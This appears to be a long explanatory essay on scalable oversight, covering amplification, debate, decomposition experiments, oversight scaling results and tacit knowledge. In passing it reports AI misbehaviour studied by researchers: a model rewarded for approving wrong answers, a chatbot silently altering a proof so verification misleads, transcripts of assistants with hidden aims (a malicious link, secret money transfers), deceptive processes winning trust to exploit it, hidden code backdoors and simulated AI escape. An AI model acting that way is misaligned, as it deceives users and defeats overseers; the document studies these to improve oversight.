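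However, the test with sums required less generalization than it appears to. Rejecting a wrong sum always earned 1 point, while approving it earned from 0.5 points at the 33 percent label to 1.5 points at the 100 percent label, with the two equal at 67 percent. Honest marking therefore already earned the most at labels below 67 percent, about half the range used in training, and the 0 percent label continued a pattern that training had rewarded. Without labels, approving a wrong sum earned an average of 1 point, the same as rejecting it, so the model had no incentive to be honest. The researchers also used true answers to choose which saved version of each model to keep, since they tested the versions at a label of about 17 percent, inside the range they had held out.

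The political test is closer to the plant, because every article in training was slanted and the label "unbiased" never appeared. Its result is weaker, though. One Claude model wrote the articles and another graded the outputs, so the researchers treat the scores as showing only the direction of the effect. The label also restored only part of the even-handedness that the slanted articles had removed. In both tests, a simulator of the better evaluator named in the label would have done as well as an honest reporter.

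## What an amplified overseer can and cannot reconstruct

A model trained on checked answers may not report honestly on everything else. Amplification tries to avoid this problem by giving the overseer enough help to work out the hidden facts herself. She can then mark the model's answers to any question and give less reward for false ones. For this to work, HCH, the idealised tree of humans that amplification approximates, must be able to work out whatever the model has learned from data.

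The tree and the model get their knowledge in different ways. The people in HCH start from what they already know and pass it to each other in words. A billion copies of the shopkeeper have a billion times her working hours, but no more experience of leases than she has. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, keeps whatever improves the predictions, even if nobody could have suggested or defended it.

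Christiano therefore gives the tree access to the training data. In the practical versions of his proposal, people in the tree can look up individual examples, and in some versions they also have tools for inspecting the trained model. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he asks which computations HCH would find hard to match and works through four cases. In three of them, training searches for a program that correctly answers historical questions and then uses it on new ones. In the other, a program designs another program.

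### Learned rules and learned simulators

HCH does best when the program reasons from rules that people can state. Christiano's example is the learned rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Suppose Bob bluffed in 50 of 100 poker hands, and his eyes twitched in 30 of the bluffs and 10 of the honest hands. A rule that gives twitching a 60 percent chance in a bluff and 20 percent otherwise makes this record about 5,600 times as likely as a rule that gives it 40 percent in every hand. Someone who initially gave the first rule a 1 percent chance of being right and the second 99 percent should now be about 98 percent sure of the first.

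Each step is easy to split up. A separate helper looks at each hand, others tally the results, and another applies Bayes' rule. Once the helpers trust the rule, together they can repeat the program's deductions and reach the same conclusions about a new hand.

An amplified overseer still needs some way to find the rule. In Christiano's idealised versions, a perfect search finds it, for example by trying every piece of advice up to a certain length and keeping whichever one HCH finds most informative. He doesn't think the practical versions would be universal without some additional mechanism.

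The program might instead contain a simulator. It could start from the positions of the atoms in a pump's shaft, apply a law of motion and calculate whether the shaft breaks. HCH can, in principle, do the same calculation for past pumps, see that the results match the records and conclude that the law is accurate. It can then run the simulator on pump 212.

The output is a list of atomic positions, but the engineers asked about a crack. They need a bridging hypothesis that links the two, such as "there is a crack wherever neighbouring layers of atoms are more than a certain distance apart". They could test it against shafts that technicians opened and found cracked. They could also check whether the "cracks" it identifies behave as cracks should, for instance by growing faster under heavier loads. A wrong hypothesis would pass these tests only by luck.

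### A method nobody can interpret

Christiano's hardest case is a program that works well but reasons in a way no human does. In his example, the program fills in a large table of numbers. A simplified version of the table for pump 212, with invented numbers, has three rows.

| | Fails tomorrow | Vibrates heavily | Has a deep crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails tomorrow** | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| **Vibrates heavily** | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
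| **Has a deep crack** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Each cell gives the probability that the properties in its row and column are both true, so the diagonal gives the probability of each property alone. The numbers must satisfy constraints. For example, the sensors show heavy vibration, so the middle row must match the diagonal. If vibration and a deep crack together guaranteed failure tomorrow, their joint probability of 0.30 could not exceed the 0.06 probability of failure, so the program evidently has no such rule. Many tables satisfy the constraints, and the program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a single number computed from all nine cells. It then outputs the top left cell, a 6 percent chance of failure.

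The program doesn't store the row names. An overseer would see nine numbers and a forecast that has usually been right, with nothing to indicate that the bottom right cell is the probability of a deep crack.

There is a mathematical argument for why this method should produce sensible probabilities, but Christiano doesn't think the overseer can depend on having it. The argument may be much harder to find than the program, and a version people could follow might be much longer than the program. He also expects some good methods to have no such argument. The overseer therefore has to use the program's track record to decide whether to trust it.

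It is fairly easy to learn that the top left cell makes good forecasts, but harder to decide whether to believe the other cells. Christiano answers that a careful Bayesian would look for the simplest explanation of the program's success and compare two candidates.

- **The method happens to work.** If you apply the constraints that the row names imply and then maximise the determinant, you get a table that forecasts well.
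- **The world is like that.** The real condition of pumps tends to correspond to tables with a large determinant, when you read the rows under those names.

If the second explanation is right, the 0.30 is evidence about a real crack. The second explanation also accounts for the constraints and the good forecasts together, while the first has to account for them separately. Suppose each extra bit of description halves an explanation's prior probability. If the first needs 30 bits for the constraints and 30 for the forecasts, and the second needs 40 bits in all, the second has a prior probability about a million times higher. If the second needed 65 bits, the first would have a prior probability 32 times higher, and the overseer would have little reason to believe the 0.30.

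Christiano hopes that the second explanation is simpler exactly when people would, on reflection, believe the table. He calls the discussion speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies here. The argument depends mostly on this hope. If a false set of row names fit the constraints slightly more neatly, the overseer would accept it and believe something false about cracks.

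### Programs that design programs

A trained system might also invent a new method and start using it with little or no testing. There would then be few past results to judge the method by. But people also trust something untested when they know why it should work. Christiano gives the example of an automated mathematician whose output has to pass a proof checker. He would trust its theorems because of how the system works, with only enough testing to catch mistakes in the code.

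If HCH is already at least as well informed as a program that designs another, it knows whatever reasons the designer had for expecting the new program to work. It can then use those reasons to evaluate the new program, and do the same for any program the new one designs. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about opaque programs that "just work". This process depends on HCH understanding the first designer, which may also be opaque if training produced it.

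### Ten thousand weak cues

Some judgements are hard to reconstruct even though the method behind them is ordinary. Suppose each lease has 10,000 yes-or-no cues, such as whether the landlord's letter uses a certain phrase or whether the accounts arrived on a Friday. Each cue is present in 51 percent of leases that end in court and 49 percent of those that don't. Assume that half of all leases end in court and that the cues are independent given the outcome.

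One cue lets the shopkeeper guess right 51 percent of the time. Adding up 100 cues raises that to about 58 percent, 1,000 cues to 74 percent, and all 10,000 to about 98 percent. A model that had learned to add them up would be an excellent forecaster, but nobody could point to a single cue that gave the answer. To reproduce its forecasts, HCH has to name the cues, test them and add them up.

Adding them up is easy to split. If each person adds ten numbers, 1,111 people can total all 10,000.

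Testing is also easy to divide up, but it takes a lot of data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one cue at the usual 5 percent significance level, the tree needs records of about 9,800 leases that went to court and 9,800 that didn't. Discussion within the tree can't replace these records, because the difference between 49 and 51 percent is far too small for anyone to have noticed.

However, the tree doesn't have to be sure of each cue separately. Suppose the archive has only 1,000 leases of each kind. A real cue would then pass the test about one time in seven. But a program that weights every cue by the difference it shows in those 2,000 leases, noise included, would get about 91 percent of new leases right. This works because the errors in the weights largely cancel while the small real differences add up. HCH could follow the same procedure if it had the list of cues.

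Naming the cues is the hard part. If a simple rule generates the candidates, such as "every phrase of up to three words", the tree can divide up the list, but the list may be enormous. If the 10,000 real cues are unmarked among a million candidates, the method that got 91 percent on 2,000 leases gets about 57 percent. If the cues only matter in combination, as vibration and temperature did in the earlier example, 10,000 cues make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Some cues may have no short description in any language. A trained network also needs data to find useful features, but it can reuse features from other tasks that nobody in the tree has listed. Later proposals have a model write the candidate claims, so people only have to judge them.

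Christiano's safeguards make naming even harder. He thinks showing people arbitrary, complicated inputs could make them behave badly, so he would limit each person in the tree to a small set of inputs. He notes that this removes any know-how that people can use only on large inputs. For example, a solicitor who gets uneasy after reading all sixty pages of a lease may feel no unease when shown only one clause.

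An overseer can avoid much of this reconstruction. Christiano has said that a universal overseer may rely on an intuition simply "because it works". He gives the example of linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the weights by hand, but he thinks a regression probably contains no knowledge that the person running it lacks. The count of 10,000 cues is a model of this kind. The shopkeeper can test its forecasts on leases that weren't used to fit it, and rely on them without naming any of the cues. She has a problem only if the model uses its cues to infer something else she wants to know and can't check, such as the landlord's solvency.

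### Ramanujan and the cost of understanding

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in ways he couldn't explain. One puzzle was to find the house on a street where the house numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. The houses are numbered from 1 to *n*, with *n* between 50 and 500. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of this kind. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and then it had come to him. The answer for this street is house 204 of 288, and it takes a minute to check that the numbers on each side add up to 20,706.

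In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu used Ramanujan as a test of universality. If HCH is universal, it should be at least as well informed as an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu agreed that breaking reasoning into explicit verbal steps is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them. But he saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as he knew, no mathematician since had reasoned in the same style.

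A commenter guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, work out why it succeeds, and then reason the same way. The commenter found this plausible but doubted that HCH could do it efficiently. Christiano wanted the overhead to be a constant factor, so that a tree with a budget of *kn* would be at least as well informed as a computation with a budget of *n*. With *k* = 10, matching a computation of a trillion steps would take ten trillion steps. But if untangling *n* steps took *n*² steps, it would take a trillion trillion. To understand this prover, the overseer might also need a good new theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

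In another reply, a commenter suggested accepting only computations the tree can understand within its budget and treating the rest as suspect, though they didn't think Christiano was arguing for this. The rule would be safer, but it would reject a prover like Ramanujan, and anyone who didn't follow it could gain an advantage by using such a prover.

Christiano argues that HCH, as the overseer, only has to know the facts that the model knows, which he considers a narrower task than reverse-engineering the model to fully understand what it does. In Ramanujan's case, the overseer can check many of his theorems, conclude that his intuition is reliable, and trust it on a new one. The overseer has to do more only when the same intuition also implies facts that nobody can check. Even then, it can reason that "this process outputs true statements" is a simpler claim than "this process outputs true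 statements only where I can check".

The commenter objected that the second claim might still have a probability of almost 50 percent, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on many such inferences. Christiano asked where that figure came from, and added that a process that was right only on checked cases would probably not be catastrophic unless it was also working to cause harm. Both points seem fair, but small probabilities of error add up. If each inference has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 inferences is about 10 percent. Christiano also accepted that the argument can fail badly if the process produces true statements to win trust that it will later exploit. The overseer would then need to know what is happening inside the process, since the outputs would look the same either way.

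### Checked proofs without the insight

Mathematics now offers a large-scale example of results that people can check without being able to reproduce the thinking behind them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of new results from an unreleased model. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families, and the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

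OpenAI released many of the manuscripts with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean is close to an ideal case of decomposition, because each step is tiny and can be checked without the whole argument. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of the 372 problems. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

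Only ten of the proofs came with a summary of how the model attempted the problem. Many of the papers are also hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin. Mathematicians may eventually understand these proofs, and OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

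Even when there is a written explanation, the checked proof may not support it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about a polynomial with a wrong proof, and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The chatbot quietly fixed the mistake and returned a correct proof. A user who saw only that the Lean code passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

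Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one lemma, the paper claims a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. In the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

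An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can ignore all of this. But if the model also made confident guesses about the 3,600 or so problems it didn't solve, a proof checker couldn't help the overseer decide whether to believe them. Most questions an overseer might ask about pumps or landlords have the same problem, because no tool can check whether a landlord is going broke the way Lean checks a proof.

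### Christiano's verdict in 2020

In January 2019, Christiano thought that a careful Bayesian could probably learn to trust even the table of numbers, though he called his argument speculative. In June 2020, he judged it not very plausible that amplification or debate could be enough on their own as AI systems became more capable. Eventually, he wrote, a model would learn something that the amplified overseer never works out, and that distillation therefore can't pass on.

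He still called iterated amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up", because it addresses other gaps between people and their models, such as speed, size, experience and algorithmic sophistication. He also thought the difficulty with inaccessible information was not specific to amplification, and he knew of no other approach that made progress on it.

A commenter asked Christiano whether he had become more pessimistic. He said he was no more pessimistic about amplification or alignment overall, and was trying to pin down the hard cases. The commenter had understood his earlier plan as using amplification to build an AI that helps people keep their options open, by acting on what they would want in the short term if they had thought it through. The commenter guessed that even those wants might be inaccessible. Christiano agreed, because they depend on how good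 a situation really is, and that judgement is inaccessible.

When asked for more examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce, he said that in one sense the only one that matters is how well an action would position someone to flourish over the long term. That depends on which technologies will turn out to be valuable, the political situation, and whether someone is manipulating the person or their surroundings. A tree of humans can discuss each of these at any length, but a model's estimates may come from internal features that only trial and error has validated. The tree may be unable to reach them, either by checking the answers or by transfer from things it can check.

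## Experiments on splitting hard questions into easier ones

Christiano worries about knowledge that even an enormous tree of people could not reconstruct. The experiments so far have used small teams, or one person working with a model, on questions whose answers the researchers already had. A failure supports Christiano's worry only if nobody involved could have found the answer. In most of the failures below, somebody could have found the answer, but it was lost during the procedure.

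### One step each

In 2018 Ought, a non-profit research lab, began testing amplification with people under the name *factored cognition*. Ought asked whether a group can do hard thinking when each member sees only a small part of the problem. In one series of experiments, programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles, and each had only the code and notes left by the programmers before them. They solved some of the puzzles.

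*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a later experiment by Ought that came closer to oversight. Ought wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step, without seeing the review or the other steps. The group caught some false claims, because an argument for a false claim often contains an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even in short arguments, and Ought called the method brittle. Anyone could have settled these claims by reading the review, so the weakness was in the procedure.

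OpenAI researchers tried decomposition on a larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each stage without reading the book. The final summaries matched human-written ones for about 5 percent of books. One likely difficulty is that a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of what happens in chapter 30, so someone judging the chapter 2 summary has no reason to want it included.

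### Delegating the uncertain parts

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini split questions on which it was least confident into subtasks, about nine per question on average. GPT-5-mini answered all the subtasks and passed those where its confidence was below 0.8, about one in five, to a paid online rater. It then combined the answers into a final one. For comparison, other raters answered the same questions without help, and GPT-5-mini answered them alone.

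The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers. The human results are majority votes.

| Task | Questions | Raters alone | GPT-5-mini alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions that need web searches | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Questions about long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
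| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Spotting deception by an AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

The gains are small when counted this way. Delegation got two more factual questions and two more very hard questions right than the raters did alone. The factual result is still plausible, because many of the factual questions chain together facts that a person can look up separately, and GPT-5-mini passed nearly half of the subtasks for these questions to people. On the long stories, raters received only 0.5 percent of the subtasks, and delegation scored the same as GPT-5-mini alone. The gain over unaided readers there mostly shows that GPT-5-mini read long stories better than they did, and is little evidence about people working on parts of a problem.

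The science questions went badly for a different reason. They required people to combine several pieces of expert knowledge at once, which chemists and physicists have but these raters did not. On some questions GPT-5-mini assigned high confidence to every subtask, sent none to a person, and still reached the wrong answer. The comparison also somewhat overstates how well the unaided raters did, because the interface always listed the correct option first and people chose the first option unusually often.

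### How the question disappeared

The deception tasks used transcripts of conversations and computer work by AI assistants, some of which had a hidden aim. Raters had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced fourteen subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them with high confidence. No subtask in either case was about whether the assistant had a hidden aim.

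Xu and colleagues concluded that the model had divided up the content of the conversation instead of the question about it, so the subtasks could all be answered correctly without helping to answer that question. Tasks with a third assistant, which defended false answers to factual questions, went slightly better because the subtasks at least checked the false claim. But the two subtasks given to people asked about sources and alternative motives, not deception.

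This diagnosis alone doesn't explain a score as low as 0 out of 17. About a third of the transcripts in the full collections were honest, so a procedure that always answered "not suspicious" should have got around six right. Perhaps the low-confidence questions included very few honest transcripts, or the combined output often didn't answer the yes-or-no question.

Either way, the information was available. The raters got 9 of the 17 right by reading the transcripts themselves, and GPT-5-mini got 14, but the splitting method discarded information that both could see. A person in HCH might make the same mistake, since she chooses what to ask her helpers and they know only what she passes on. But a better prompt or a more careful person could avoid it.

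### A repair that brought people closer to the model

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) redesigned delegation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Their model, from Google's Gemini family, first states the overall objective, then explains how each subtask relates to it. It can split unresolved subtasks further, and the rater reviews the final answer. The researchers tested this and other methods on 3,957 safety-related questions with 416 raters.

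With the new version, the raters' majority answer was right 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent without help. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini got right when it worked alone, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent on those it got wrong. That is roughly 290 more correct answers on the first group and 210 fewer on the second, where an overseer trying to catch the model's errors needs to be right.

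The interface may explain much of this. It filled in the model's answer wherever the model was confident, and on one large set of questions about cultural knowledge it filled in 96 percent of the subtasks. In most sessions on that set, the raters only had to review the model's answers, and a plausible answer already on the screen is easy to accept. Unaided raters had supplied many of the missing corrections, so the knowledge was available here too. However, Shi and colleagues ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies, and random assignment was not established, so differences between the groups of raters could account for some of the change.

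The same tendency appears with simpler kinds of help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a version of GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then let them question it about difficult problems. Half of the 192 participants in the first study read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they began. This made no overall difference, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including incorrect ones.

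Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had beaten both the chatbot and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. A person could have done well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest, but that strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

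### An argument with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), written by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano after experiments in which people debated physics puzzles, describes a problem that better interfaces would not solve. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion out of steps that each look sound. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a flaw without being able to say where it is.

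Suppose a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, which may be infeasible to find. Debater A claims that the number is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and asserts of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. Debater B knows that A is wrong but can only guess which range to attack, so 999 times out of 1,000, B attacks a true statement and loses.

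In this example, B could win by showing the judge the quick test. Many questions have no such test, especially those where B's confidence comes from a learned intuition about which conclusions tend to be true.

Letting B win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere wouldn't solve the problem, because B could say the same about every long argument, including the correct ones. The judge can't tell the cases apart by looking at the steps, because a tiny doubt about each step is enough to make the conclusion unreliable. An independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error per step was tolerable over the 100 inferences in the Ramanujan example, but it gives an argument of 1,000 steps only a 37 percent chance of containing no errors, and one of 10,000 steps a 0.005 percent chance.

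To trust a 1,000-step argument, the judge would have to distinguish a 99.9 percent chance that a step is correct from a chance much closer to 100 percent. Even showing with 95 percent confidence that a judge's error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 test cases without a mistake.

The lease debate over 1,024 charges worked only because B could locate the error at every halving. In the prime example, neither debater has enough computing power to locate the error. B does know the fact that matters, that A's conclusion is false, but the rules of the debate give B no way to use it.

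### Estimating instead of pointing

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras change the rules so that B no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The *prover* splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
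4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until it reaches something a person can judge directly.

In the prime example, the estimator can say 99.9 percent for every range. If the judge multiplies these figures, the prover's conclusion has less than an even chance of being true. To defend it, the prover must find ranges where 99.9 percent is a bad estimate. But the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't do this reliably. Its ignorance, which made the original trick easy, is now a disadvantage. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with an amount of computation comparable to its opponent's.

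The most demanding assumption is *stability*, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cause only a small change in the probability of the conclusion. Without it, an estimator could defeat an honest prover by slightly lowering every probability. Suppose the claim is that at least 300 of the factory's 400 pumps will run for another month, and each pump has a 95 percent chance. Lowering every estimate to 94.9 percent reduces the expected number of running pumps from 380 to 379.6, and the claim remains almost certain. But suppose the claim is that none of the 400 shafts has a crack. Lowering the estimated probability that each shaft is free of cracks from 100 to 99.9 percent reduces the probability of the claim to 67 percent.

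So the protocol works when an honest prover can find a stable argument. For the claim about cracks, the prover would need a different argument, perhaps one based on how the factory made and tested the shafts. It is unknown how often true answers have stable arguments. Claims that nothing is wrong anywhere seem like the hardest cases, and overseers often want to establish such claims, for example that no line of a program contains sabotage. The theorem also assumes that the players play well and that people judge the smallest claims accurately. It doesn't show that training would produce such players.

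### How oversight fares as the gap grows

The experiments so far compare methods at one level of capability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study what happens as the overseer falls further behind. They had language models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and an adversary, and rated them with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games in eleven.

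They then fitted lines relating each model's skill at a game to its general ability, and used these to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability. Oversight could happen in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and they chose the number of stages that worked best. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of four stages succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds 66 percent of the time.

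| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the group find the player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate results are less impressive than they look, since a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. A more encouraging result is that, on one set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters were no better at winning. If that held generally, overseers could catch up by improving at judging.

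The games also differ in whether the overseer could have known the answer. In Backdoor Code the overseer sees the whole program, and a good enough reader could find the change. Stronger adversaries did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because those backdoors were harder to spot. In Mafia only the hostile player knows the secret role, and the others have to infer it from behaviour, so some failures may be unavoidable. The researchers extrapolated these percentages along fitted lines, for models they had instructed to act as adversaries. Engels and colleagues caution that their games are much simpler than real oversight. I read the table more as a comparison between games than as a forecast.

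### Specialists who can only say no

In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask people only to rule out answers in their own field, rather than to solve parts of a question as in decomposition. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it isn't a heart condition.

Suppose a model names the cause of each past pump failure from four options: crack, bearing, seal or motor. For each failure, the engineers choose one of four specialists at random and ask whether the cause was in that specialist's area. A "no" rules out one wrong option. If the model is right, it never names a ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it does so one time in three. So if it names the ruled-out option in 10 percent of cases, it must be wrong in about 30 percent. For *K* options, with *q* the share of answers that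 avoid the ruled-out option,

estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Here that gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Nobody had to know the right answer to any of the questions counted as failures. But at 70 percent accuracy with four options, the engineers need almost four "no" answers to match the precision of one full answer.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on existing benchmarks. When a model sorted medical abstracts by disease category, they estimated its accuracy at 70.4 percent from full answers and 68.8 percent from "no" answers alone. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries, the estimates were 19.4 and 10.8 percent, and the second was so noisy that it was nearly useless. They also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents. The resulting agents beat handwritten designs on science, maths and medical questions.

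The researchers generated the "no" answers from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so every one was correct. Specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies their effect. If the model is always right but 2 percent of the "no" answers wrongly rule out the true option, the estimate is 94 percent with four options and 70 percent with 16.

The method draws on knowledge spread across several people, so it can evaluate a model on questions that none of them could answer alone. It requires each specialist to recognise a problem in their own area. At the radioactive plant, the seal and motor specialists might be able to do this from the sensor readings, but nobody there can rule out a crack.

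## Human experts who cannot say what they know

Each specialist in Yin and colleagues' scheme has to recognise a problem in their own field but doesn't have to explain how they recognised it, which many experts couldn't do. A mechanic may hear that a pump is about to fail while its readings are still normal, and only be able to say that it sounds wrong. This is *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses reliably but can't put into words. Researchers were trying to draw it out of people long before anyone tried to do so with neural networks.

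### Knowing more than one can tell

The best-known statement of the idea is "we can know more than we can tell", from *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he had written that he could ride a bicycle but couldn't tell anyone how he kept his balance. He argued that people can describe what they attend to, but are unsure or ignorant of what they rely on while attending to something else. A mechanic judging a pump by its sound attends to the state of the pump and relies on the details of the sound. If she concentrates on one rattle, she may lose the impression that made the rattle informative.

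There is nothing secret about how a bicycle stays up. A rider who leans at an angle θ has to steer into a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where v is the speed and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the curve has a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Hardly anyone who can ride knows this formula, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner falling off. So "telling" can mean describing what a skill does or passing the skill on. An overseer often needs only the description. The engineers want the length of the crack, and don't need to be able to sense cracks themselves.

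The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that the single word "tacit" covers three different obstacles, which Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), separates.

- **Relational** tacit knowledge could go into words if somebody made the effort. It stays unsaid because people keep it to themselves, assume that others have it, or don't realise that it matters.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is what human bodies and brains can do without their owners being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
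- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society. A cyclist in traffic needs to know what drivers in that town expect of cyclists, and picks this up by living there. In his review of the book, Keith Taber reports that Collins sees individuals as parasites who feed on knowledge located in society.

### A laser that would not lase

Collins had been working on the subject since *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), a study of laser builders. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure when others had managed only about half that. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

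Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on somebody who had worked in one. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins added that help from a middleman who hadn't built the laser didn't work either.

Scientists withheld some of the missing information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that the work was done but never enough for anyone else to do it. Another scientist said he answered visitors' questions with the truth, "but not the whole truth", so visitors who didn't know what to ask did not learn the rest.

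But the builders also couldn't explain their own lasers. One had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. One source laboratory gave its visitors the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one laboratory tried and couldn't manage. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The length of one lead mattered much more, as Collins explained in an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, whether or not they knew why.

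"Keep this lead short" is an easy instruction to write, so the knowledge was what Collins later called relational. An editorial in *Nature* describes a similar case. Western researchers needed a greased thread to match a Russian group's results, and they tried lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

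The study covers one device and a few laboratories, and Collins accepts that somebody could have reinvented the laser without help. But the study does show that people can transfer a working method without understanding it, by copying the whole arrangement. They could tell whether they had succeeded, because the laser either produced a beam or didn't.

### Asking experts for their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers wanted experts to explain their knowledge so it could be built into *expert systems*, programs that solved problems in a narrow field using a large store of knowledge about it, often in the form of if-then rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, named the people who built these systems "knowledge engineers". According to *Learning Linear Causal Models*, the engineers interviewed or tested experts to find compact representations of what the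 experts understood. This was slow and difficult enough to become known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*.

An engineer working with the pump mechanic might ask how she can tell that a bearing is failing. She says that the pump vibrates heavily and runs hot. The engineer writes a rule, runs it on fifty old cases, and shows her a pump that the rule flagged and she had passed. She says that pump had just restarted, and pumps always run hot after a restart. He adds an exception, and then has to add another after the next batch of cases.

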